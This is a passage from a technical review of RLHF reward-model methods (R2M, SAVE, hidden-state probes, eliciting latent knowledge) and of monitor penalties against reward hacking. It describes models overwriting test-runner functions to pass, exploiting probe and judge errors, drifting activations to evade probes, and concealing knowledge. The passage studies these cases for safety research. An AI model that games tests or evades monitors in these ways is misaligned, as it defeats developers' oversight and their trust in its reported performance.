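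Minimising the entropy can't directly widen the gaps between scores, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. Scores of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 give the same shares and entropy as 1, 2, 3 and 6. The entropy falls when one answer stands out more clearly from the rest, relative to the group's spread. Huang and colleagues claim that minimising the entropy widens the gaps, but only the Bradley-Terry part directly favors wider gaps.

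### Results

For the dialogue experiments, the researchers trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 51,200 of the models' own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with RLOO.

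| Source of the reward | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Fixed reward model (ordinary RLOO) | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Reward model with extra training on labelled UltraFeedback pairs | 30.5% | 32.2% |
| Reward model with an updated scoring head alone | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 38.2% |
| R2M without the Bradley-Terry loss | 31.5% | 35.7% |
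| R2M without the entropy loss | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| R2M with random noise in place of the policy's states | 25.4% | 26.4% |
| R2M without updates to the reward model | 24.4% | 27.4% |

R2M gained 6.1 points over ordinary RLOO. Updating the scoring head alone gave 2.6 of those points, and adding the cross-attention and the policy's states gave the other 3.5. R2M's answers were 8% shorter on average than ordinary RLOO's, so longer answers don't explain the gain. With GRPO, R2M raised the win rate from 29.5% to 35.6%. For the smaller Qwen policy with RLOO, it raised the win rate from 21.9% to 24.8%, and updating the head alone gave 23.2%. The tables give no ranges over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how far to trust differences of one or two points.

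R2M also improved summaries of forum posts written by a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared them with reference summaries, and the model's win rate rose from 75.3% with ordinary RLOO to 81.6% with R2M. The same kind of update to the scoring head, made without the policy's hidden states, lowered the win rate to 66.9%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the hidden states matter.

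The researchers tested the reward model itself on 1,024 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback's test set, counting how often it gave the preferred answer the higher score. The original reward model was right on 72.3% of the pairs. Adding the untrained cross-attention lowered this to 68.3% with Qwen's states and 69.2% with LLaMA's. After training, R2M reached 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively.

### Where the improvement could come from

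Nobody labels any answers during R2M's training. The reward model's own scores determine which of two answers counts as preferred, and the Bradley-Terry loss falls only if the gap between their scores widens. If the reward model overrates apologies and the highest-scoring answer contains one, the update will tend to raise the score for apologies further. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns of this problem when judges and policies adapt to each other without outside checks, because both can settle on the same shortcuts. Yet R2M's accuracy on labelled pairs rose by five to six points, so it must have learned something useful.

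One explanation is that the highest-scored answer in a group is usually better than the lowest-scored one, even if the reward model is unreliable in between. Training on these clearer cases might then improve its judgement of harder ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, tested almost the same method without hidden states. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to update a reward model with three billion weights on the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each prompt. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 76.0% before training, and afterwards it was 76.0% with answers from one policy and 76.1% with answers from another.

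They also show how the method can go wrong. Asked for the topic of a passage about early colour film, the policy produced "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both are correct, but the reward model scored them 7.469 and 7.719, and the update used this small difference as a preference. The reward model and benchmarks differ from those in the R2M experiments, but this result makes it unlikely that training the reward model on its own rankings explains all of R2M's accuracy gain.

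The policy's states could also contribute knowledge that the reward model lacks. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had already been trained to favor helpful answers, so their states may contain additional information about quality. Combining two imperfect judges often works better than using either alone. If this is the explanation, the states of a frozen copy of the original policy should work about as well, and the "real-time" part of the method would add little.

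In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues credit the gains to the trained integration of policy feedback, but their controls can't separate the effect of the changing policy's feedback from that of a second reading of the text. Replacing the states with noise removes both and also adds noise to the score, so it isn't surprising that the policy did worse than with ordinary RLOO. The version with an updated scoring head has no cross-attention and therefore far fewer adjustable weights. A fair comparison would keep the cross-attention and let it read either a frozen copy of the policy, which Huang and colleagues did not test, or the reward model's own token states.

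There is also reason to doubt that using states that change as the policy trains should help. A fixed answer's quality stays the same during training, so an ideal judge would always give it the same score. Its states do change, and R2M has to learn to ignore any changes irrelevant to quality. Fresh states could still help if they showed that the policy had produced an answer by exploiting the reward model. But R2M has no labels for such cases, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats a successful exploit as the preferred answer.

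The accuracy test shows that R2M became better at judging a fixed set of answers. Those answers came from UltraFeedback rather than from the trained policy, so the test doesn't show that R2M kept up with the policy either. Showing that would require labelled pairs of answers that the policy wrote late in training.

Part of the policy's improvement may come from wider gaps between scores rather than better judgement. The Bradley-Terry loss widens these gaps, which makes the advantages in RLOO larger. Doubling every gap shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty as much as halving β, the weight of the penalty. R2M's policies did move further from the reference model than those trained with ordinary RLOO. But R2M also helped with GRPO, which removes this effect by dividing by the standard deviation, so wider gaps can't be the whole explanation. Running ordinary RLOO with a smaller β would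 show how much they matter. When Ackermann and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own method for correcting reward models, tuning β improved ordinary training, but not enough to match their method.

### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues support R2M with a theorem that sets upper limits on the average error of the two reward models:

error of R2M ≤ √(1 − γ) · C + S

error of the ordinary reward model ≤ C + S

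Here γ is the average cosine similarity between R2M's fused state and an ideal one, C is a limit on the error due to a poor state, and S grows with the difference between the policy's current outputs and its original ones. If γ is 0.36, the first term for R2M is 0.8 · C, which is 20% lower than C.

The theorem assumes that γ is above zero, meaning that the fused states are at least somewhat useful. The researchers don't measure γ and couldn't do so directly, because the ideal state is unknown. The proof also assumes that, with the ideal state and no change in the policy's outputs, the reward model would reproduce human preferences exactly. R2M's upper limit on error is lower than an ordinary reward model's, but its actual error may not be, because the ordinary model's error could be far below its limit while R2M's is close to its own.

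More importantly, S is the same in both lines. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that hidden states reduce the part of the error that grows as the policy changes, although this is the problem R2M is meant to solve. The researchers add a corollary stating that the relative benefit increases as the policy's outputs shift, but their formulas imply the opposite. Suppose C is 10 and γ is 0.36. R2M then lowers the limit by 20% when S is 0 (from 10 to 8), but by only 10% when S is 10 (from 20 to 18).

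### What machine judges leave open

The experiments contain no new human judgements. A language model judged the dialogue answers on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The labels in UltraFeedback also came from a machine, although Huang and colleagues describe them as human preferences. Wang and colleagues cite the dataset as an example of labels from an external judge model. R2M's 78.6% is therefore a rate of agreement with a machine judge. If that judge, the reward model and the AlpacaEval judge all give higher scores to the same confident tone or tidy formatting, a policy can improve on every measure without giving people better answers. Length control corrects only for bias related to the length of answers.

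Overoptimization is also hard to rule out from a final win rate. The researchers argue that R2M resists it, because the policy moved further from the reference model and still won more comparisons. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether quality had already peaked and begun to fall. To check, they would need to track an independent measure of quality throughout training, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model. The researchers also cite R2M's higher average rewards as a sign that its scores are reliable. But R2M's rewards and the ordinary model's came from different scorers, and Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a higher average isn't evidence of better quality.

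A second team, Wang and colleagues, got smaller gains from R2M when they ran it as a baseline with GRPO, a smaller reward model, GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference model. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which both teams used as a policy, the length-controlled win rate rose by 1.1 points, from 16.3% to 17.5%, but the raw win rate fell from 24.4% to 21.1%. The original paper reported a length-controlled gain of 3.1 points over GRPO for this policy. With the stronger Qwen3-4B, the length-controlled rate rose by only 0.3 points, although the raw rate rose by 2.5. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have spent less effort on tuning R2M. Still, theirs is the only outside test covered here, and it suggests that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the setup.

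### Remedies that don't need the policy's states

The competing method, SAVE, also trains the reward model on the policy's current answers but labels them differently. It adds a component to the reward model that predicts the policy's average score on a prompt, and uses that prediction as an anchor. Answers that score well above the anchor count as good, and answers that score well below it count as bad. In the film example the anchor was 5.375, so both correct answers counted as good and SAVE did not train the reward model to prefer one over the other. At first, SAVE ignores answers that score within 1.1 points of the anchor, but this margin shrinks to zero by the middle of training.

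SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy from 76.0% to 76.7% with answers from Qwen2.5-3B and to 77.3% with answers from Qwen3-4B. Further training on fixed UltraFeedback pairs gave 76.4%, less than a point below either result. SAVE's policies had higher length-controlled win rates than R2M's, by 0.4 points for the smaller policy and 1.3 for the larger. Training took 29 hours instead of 26. SAVE relies on the reward model's own scores, so it can reinforce that model's confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SAVE with human judges.

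Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged during reinforcement learning and discourage the policy from writing answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compress each response into a vector that keeps information about preferences and discards as much else as possible. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had vectors far from those of the original policy's answers.

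They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the original answers vary in each direction:

D² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

where z is the vector for a new answer, and m and Σ are the average and covariance of the original answers. Suppose the vectors have two independent numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a new answer differs from the average by 3 in both. Then D² = 9/1 + 9/9 = 10. If the original answers follow a normal distribution, the chance of a value at least this large is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. With a threshold of 1%, the method flags the answer as hacked. Miao and colleagues use the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop training, and they subtract a penalty based on the distance from the reward.

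This penalty restricts the policy less than a KL penalty, because the policy can change its wording freely as long as the compressed vector stays in the usual range. But it could also discourage good answers, since a policy that learned to solve a new kind of problem might move away from its original answers. It would also miss a hack whose compressed vector stays in the usual range.

The remaining approach is to recalibrate the judge on separate data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does this for a policy that writes critiques of answers. At each step, the researchers first use a set-aside part of the data to update the model that scores the critiques, then use that model to reward critiques on the rest. The judge therefore adapts to the policy's current critiques before its scores affect the policy.

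In the reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues, each pair of original answers A and B gets the weight

w = π(A) π(B) / (π₀(A) π₀(B))

where π is the current policy and π₀ the one that wrote the answers. These weights vary enormously for long answers, so a few pairs could dominate training. The researchers therefore raised them to the power of 0.001 in their language model experiments. A pair with a raw weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰ then counts only about 10% less than a pair with a weight of 1. With such mild weighting, it is surprising that the retrained reward model helped as much as it did. The result also held up when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model both as the source of the labels and as the final judge. The win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training.

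Unlike R2M and SAVE, this method keeps using the original preference labels throughout training, which prevents the reward model from merely reinforcing its own rankings. It requires the probability that the original policy would write each answer, which rules out many public datasets. It also gives the reward model no information about answers unlike those in the original comparisons.

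## Why a reading of the model's state is not a reading of human intent

Developers train a probe or a reward model to predict a labeller's verdicts, and they use those verdicts as a proxy for what people want. Inferring human intent from the hidden state therefore takes three steps: from the state to a score, from the score to the labeller's verdict, and from the verdict to what people want. Any of these steps can fail even when the other two are sound.

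A readout can pick up the wrong property of the hidden state. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements from a fact-checking website were correct. The statements also leaned left or right politically, which was unrelated to their accuracy. The methods that had no labels for this task were mostly probes, and almost all of them agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones.

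A score can also stop matching the verdict it was trained to predict. Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown probe predicted a program's verdicts almost perfectly until the policy, trained on the probe's score, learned to write wrong answers that the probe rated highly.

Human labels can also be wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) recruited five annotators for a task at which pretrained language models are far better than people. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct on the test questions. A probe that reproduced these labels exactly would be wrong on the other 40%. If a machine supplies the labels, the probe learns the machine's mistakes instead. Goodfire's labels came from Gemini, and R2M's came from the reward model's own rankings.

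### How the errors combine

Suppose a grader agrees with people on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a probe agrees with the grader on 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The probe then agrees with people when neither error occurs or when both do, because two reversals of a yes-or-no answer cancel out:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the probe's disagreements with the grader are not independent of the grader's errors, the same two rates allow the probe to agree with people on anywhere from 80% to 100% of questions. Agreement is 80% if the probe disagrees with the grader only on questions the grader gets right, and 100% if it disagrees on exactly the questions the grader gets wrong.

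These figures apply to one fixed set of answers, and training changes the answers. Suppose people approve of 500 out of 1,000 answers, and the probe correctly classifies 82% of those and 82% of the rest. It accepts 410 answers that people approve of and 90 that they don't. The probe is a fixed function that makes the same mistake on the same text every time, so the policy can learn to produce answers that the probe wrongly accepts. The policy couldn't learn this if the mistakes were random.

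Suppose ten of those 90 bad answers contain a phrase that makes the probe accept any answer. Reinforcement learning favors the phrase wherever it appears, and adding a phrase is easier than solving a problem. Once the policy uses it in every answer, the probe accepts everything. Even if half the answers are still good, the probe's agreement with human judgments falls from 82% to 50%, and its errors, which were scattered before training, now all come from the phrase.

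### What is represented, what is true and what people endorse

If training has fixed a wrong date in a policy's weights, a probe that perfectly reported what the policy represents as true would give that date a high score. A lie detector wouldn't flag the date either, because the policy represents it as true. Better probes can't fix this, since the correct date may not be in the hidden states at all.

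What a person would endorse can also depend on things that are not facts about the world, such as personal taste. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* imagines someone who loves poems about the sun. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the preferred one always mentioned the word "sun", then asked Llama 70B which poem was better. Their method for drawing out a model's knowledge without labels failed, as they intended, because the model had no way of knowing the person's taste.

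Some claims have no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good readout would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. For every method that lacked labels for the task, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variance in the scores, so the scores for politics were about as extreme as those for maths. Using such a score as a reward would train the model to favour one side of a political dispute as if that side were the correct answer.

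### Rewarding a model's own certainty

Several training methods reward the policy for being certain, without checking whether it is right. Some use its output probabilities, and others sample several answers to each problem and reward those that agree with the majority. A probe that had learned only to detect certainty would supply much the same reward, though these methods don't use probes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that rewarding low uncertainty helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful probability and its confidence tracks correctness.

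He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does to a single problem. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β the weight of the KL penalty, one round of training can raise p at most to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose a policy gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. With β at 1, three full rounds raise the probability of the wrong answer to 93% and cut that of the right one to 4%. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The outcome depends on which answer was more likely at the start.

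The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding answers that the model gave a high probability. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its top answer stayed the same and became more probable.

They also tried five certainty rewards on a set of about 17,000 problems. Majority voting at first kept up with training on the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly all the settings eventually got worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewards that average certainty over the tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

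Training on 128 problems or fewer caused no collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. In one run on 32 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers but still improved on two separate maths tests, so entrenching errors on some problems doesn't always damage performance on others. The model may have learned something useful other than the answers themselves, such as how to format them. Citing earlier work, He and colleagues give this explanation for early gains.

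Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory of why the number of problems matters, which also shows how errors come to be shared. In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one of them for problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects the answers. The shared part could be a preference for a certain number or format. Majority voting pushes each problem toward the answer it already favors. With N problems, each u gets only 1/N of the training signal, but v collects the signal from every problem.

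While the policy is still undecided, a chance shift in v tips some majorities the same way, and those majorities push v further. The shift dies away if the individual problems settle first. Adding problems makes each one settle more slowly but doesn't slow the shift's growth, so with a large enough set, the policy ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

In Ding's simulations, this happened once λ²NG passed about 2.6, where G is larger when the policy starts less certain. If λ is 0.1 and the policy initially gives each favored answer a probability of 62%, G is 0.51 and the threshold is about N = 500 problems. Halving λ roughly quadruples this threshold. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, but the theory's numerical predictions for that network were poorly calibrated.

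Ding studied majority votes, which feed back on themselves in a way that a frozen probe doesn't. But if a frozen probe overrates a phrase on every prompt, the weights that produce the phrase get the same signal from every prompt, so errors shared across prompts have a similar advantage with a frozen probe.

Most fixes restore a check on correctness. *ConfClip* (2025) rewards a correct answer by the model's confidence and penalizes a wrong answer by the same amount, so confident errors receive the largest penalties. The model could then reduce its penalty by giving wrong answers with low confidence, so the researchers had to limit the range of the reward. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) divides each wrong answer's probability by its probability under the reference model. If the ratio is above 1, training has made that error more likely, and the method counts it as overconfident.

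Even rewards for verified answers can make a model's certainty a less reliable signal. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning that grades whole answers as right or wrong inherently produces overconfidence. A developer who plans to use a model's certainty after such training should recheck its calibration.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Certainty rewards fail when the model is wrong, but another problem arises when the model is right and the labeller is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system has to represent the tampering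 to predict the footage correctly, but a person watching the footage sees a safe diamond.

The proposal is to add a "reporter", which reads the system's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A probe is a simple reporter. People can train a reporter only on cases they understand, and two different kinds would give the right answers in all of those cases. The direct translator reports what the system represents, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

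Christiano and colleagues look for better labels that would separate the two reporters, and then for ways in which each attempt could fail.

| Source of the labels | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| A person who tampers with the vault on purpose and so knows what happened | The reporter simulates a more thorough person, who checks every trick a human could think of |
| People whose understanding AI assistants have improved | The system has learned things that would cost too much to turn into human science |
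| People who adopt the most predictive model of the world that a computer search can find | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |

They also consider training penalties that favor the direct translator and conclude that these are insufficient too. They reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it would go wrong, so a method they reject could still work on the models people actually build.

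Some experiments are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found, according to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), that linear probes could recover correct answers from hidden states even when the model's output was wrong. *Split Personality Training* uses a second persona trained inside the model instead of an outside decoder, which gives the persona direct access to the model's states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good the oversight is, in the hope that it will later answer as if to an ideal evaluator. Both methods depend on training generalizing correctly to cases people cannot check, which Christiano and colleagues doubt.

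Hidden states may not be the best place to look for knowledge that a model conceals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The most effective way to uncover it was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to hidden states.

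### Probes without labels

If human labels lead a probe to imitate people, one answer is to train it without labels. Burns and colleagues proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. It takes a claim and adds "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to the other. It then subtracts the average state of each group, so that the added word alone doesn't separate them. The probe outputs a probability of truth for each copy, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

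(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. On ten datasets, the method did better than asking the model directly.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the same test. Suppose each prompt mentions a character who either agrees or disagrees with the claim. A probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the character agrees, and the reverse when the character disagrees. Its loss would be zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe, so the two can't be told apart by their loss. In the experiments, the probes found whichever feature was most prominent.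 Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Canavan and colleagues' results fit this account. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only sometimes. The researchers also chose which end of the scale meant "true" for fully unsupervised probes by checking which gave the higher AUROC, which made the tests easier for those probes. In real use, nobody would have the labels to make that choice or to notice that the probe had failed.

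### Whether the policy learns what its evaluator pays for

A human simulator needs some representation of how evaluators judge. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, or PRIME, investigates whether reinforcement learning strengthens that representation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete test suite that the model could fool in three ways. Throughout training, they showed the model the same set of honest and hacked solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Because the solutions stayed the same, any change in the assessments came from the model.

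GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each assessment from 0 to 5. The researchers took the model's hidden states at training step 200, from the point just before it began each assessment. For each of the three abilities, they used the difference between the mean hidden states of high- and low-scoring cases as a direction, and applied that same direction to the whole training run. On held-out examples, the directions predicted high scores with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90.

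| Ability | Step at which it appeared in hidden states | Step at which it appeared in written assessments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the evaluator's verdict | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained cheating began only around step 164. At about step 180, the researchers began rewarding one copy of the model using the complete test suite. Cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model had not lost what it learned about the faulty tests. It still showed all three abilities on about 73% of the known hacks. When the faulty tests returned, cheating rose back to 25% in only 22 steps.

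A model can have knowledge of the evaluator without tending to exploit it. In a comparison of models, an instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest combined score but cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models. Removing the three directions from the main model's hidden states cut cheating by 26 percentage points, which suggests that the directions affect behavior, but it also increased ordinary failures.

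A high correctness score doesn't rule out sincere error, because the judges rewarded clear, well-argued assessments whether or not they were right, and they didn't see the test results. A model that argued confidently for a hacked solution could score 5. At step 40, the model's reasoning defended 82% of the known hacks as correct. By step 200, it defended 14% and admitted that 74% were wrong. The early rise in the score therefore doesn't show that the model could already tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

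The questions also imply that an evaluator might miss something, so they may prompt reasoning that the model would not have done by itself. They can't explain the whole result, because the combined score fell from 0.74 toward its starting level of about 0.15 under a random reward.

### The case for a simple readout

The best defence of hidden-state rewards is that every training signal is a proxy. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from person to person. An ordinary reward model learns from this feedback, and its last step is often the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe. Since neither measures human intent directly, the choice between them should depend on which makes fewer errors on new answers.

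A simple probe may be less likely than a large reward model to learn the labellers' mistakes. Training a large reward model reshapes its features to fit the labellers' choices, including the mistaken ones, while a linear probe can only reweight features that the model already has. If the mistakes are scattered, no simple combination of those features will reproduce them, and the probe may learn the rule behind the correct labels instead. It would then disagree with the grader mostly where the grader is wrong. If all its disagreements were of this kind, the probe in the earlier example with two rates of 90% would agree with people 100% of the time instead of 82%.

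Some evidence supports this. SWIFT's small readout beat a reward model fine-tuned on the same answers to competition maths problems. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.87 with the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B.

With the 8B version of Llama, however, the same method reached only 0.67, and on the fact-checking task it followed political leaning, like most of the others. A model trained on human writing represents what people believe and how they feel as well as what is true, and a simple probe may find any of these. Using a simple probe also doesn't prevent systematic mistakes, such as a grader's bias against obscure claims.

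Researchers can check which of these a probe has learned by using questions whose answers they know but their labellers often get wrong. They would train the probe on the labellers' verdicts, then look only at the questions where those verdicts were wrong. A probe that gives the correct answers there behaves like the direct translator, and one that repeats the mistakes behaves like the human simulator. The test works only where someone knows the answer, so using the probe on harder questions still requires assuming it behaves the same way there.

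## When a probe's score holds up under training and when it fails

Suppose a probe flags 40% of a policy's answers as cheating. A developer trains the policy with a penalty on the probe's score, and afterwards the probe flags only 5%. The policy may have stopped cheating. It may have switched to kinds of cheating that the probe would have missed from the start. Or it may still write the same cheating answers, but with activations that have changed so much that the probe no longer flags them.

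The score looks the same in all three cases, so the developer needs two more measurements. One is a check of the answers that doesn't depend on the probe. The other is the probe's score when the model from before training reads the new answers.

| What happened | Cheating, by independent check | Score on the original model's activations | Score on the trained policy's activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
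| The behavior went away | Low | Low | Low |
| The policy exploits errors the probe already had | High | Low | Low |
| The activations drifted | High | High | Low |

Representation drift is the difference between the last two columns:

drift = average of [s(f(x, y, θ)) − s(f(x, y, θ₀))]

where s is the probe's score, θ the policy's current weights and θ₀ its weights before training. If scores run from 0 to 1, a drift of −0.3 means that the same texts now score 0.3 lower on average. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) makes a similar separation when it trains models against probes, checking both whether the behavior improved and whether the property is still detectable.

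A policy rewarded mainly for evading a probe can learn to do so. But developers would normally combine the probe's score with a reward for doing the task, and whether the policy then learns to evade the probe depends on the details of the training.

### Penalties in a coding environment

Wong, Engels and Nanda measured all three outcomes in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning, on code, medical advice and biographies. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems.

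In the coding environment, the model earns 3 points if its code passes the tests and 0.5 if the code compiles. It can also replace the function that runs the tests with its own version, which earns the same 3 points without solving the problem. Nobody prompted or fine-tuned the model to do this, but it learned to in all ten runs that had no monitor.

The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was the deception probe described earlier, which catches only about half of the cheating in code, applied to the activations of the policy in training. The other was a text judge, the language model Qwen3 235B. With either monitor, the policy still learned to cheat in most runs. The policy trained with the probe solved slightly fewer test problems than the original model, while the one trained with the judge solved slightly more, but far fewer than a policy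 trained without the loophole.

In the runs with a probe penalty, the policy first exploited errors that the probe also made on the original model's activations. Drift, which averaged −0.24, began only after cheating had become the dominant behavior. Someone who examined only the final model would see the drift and might wrongly conclude that it had enabled the cheating.

The drift was also local. Wong and colleagues had fitted probes at five layers but penalized the score only at layer 22. Scores fell sharply there and somewhat at layer 18, but did not fall at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35.

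A better probe helped but didn't remove the problem. The task-trained probe described earlier had learned from examples of cheating in three unmonitored runs. When the researchers repeated those runs with this probe as a penalty, cheating never became established and the activations didn't drift. With seven new orderings of the problems, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations drifted by an average of −0.32. The comparison rests on only three repeated runs, and few developers could afford to do every training run twice, first to collect examples of cheating and then to train with the probe.

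Drift can't affect text judges because they don't use the policy's activations, but the policy can still exploit their errors. In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. Three other judges that weren't used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same answers, so replacing the judge would not have restored much accuracy. The policy added explanations after its code in 29% of the cheating answers, up from 5% without a monitor. The judge's instructions told it not to trust such explanations, and their correlation with its accuracy on cheating answers was only −0.03, so they account for very little of the decline.

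A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well policies trained against it would perform. Qwen3 235B judged 86% of a fixed set of answers correctly and GLM 5.1 judged 85% correctly, but policies trained against them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of the test problems, respectively. Letting the judges reason before giving a score helped Qwen3 235B and made GLM 5.1 worse.

### When cheating still pays

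To find out how much the pattern of a monitor's errors matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The policy can't exploit these errors because they follow no pattern.

The accuracy determines whether cheating is worth it on average. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, including the half point for code that compiles, and a flag reduces this to 0.5. With the 90% monitor, cheating therefore earns

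0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

The policy could solve about 35% of the problems honestly at the time when cheating usually took off. An honest attempt earns

0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so honesty pays better. The last term charges the penalty on a tenth of all honest attempts. The paper's explanation mentions false flags only on correct attempts, but that would give about 1.45, and its stated total of 1.25 requires charging the failed attempts as well.

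The same sum can be done for any monitor. Let p be the share of problems that the policy solves honestly, R the monitor's recall and F its false positive rate. Cheating earns 3.5 − 3R, assuming every cheat succeeds, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − 3F. Honesty pays better when

p > 1 − (R − F)

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Honesty pays if the policy solves more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
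| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Deception probe | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Text judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |

With the deception probe, cheating was the better strategy from the start of training, even for a policy that had not learned to exploit the probe's weaknesses. The probe missed half the cheating, so the penalty would probably have failed even if the probe's errors had been random. The penalty's failure is therefore weak evidence that policies inevitably learn to evade probes.

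The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy nevertheless matched or outperformed real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both in preventing cheating and in how many problems the policy learned to solve. Wong and colleagues conclude that the pattern of a monitor's errors may matter more than their number. The 70% monitor is the fairer comparison with the probe because the two should in theory deter cheating about equally. The 90% monitor is a much stronger deterrent, so its success is weaker evidence that the randomness of its errors matters.

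### How heavy to make the penalty

A developer can also make cheating earn less than honesty by raising the penalty. If the penalty is k times the 3 points for correct code, honesty earns more when p exceeds 1 − k(R − F). For the deception probe, that threshold is 79% when k is 0.5, 59% when k is 1 and 17% when k is 2.

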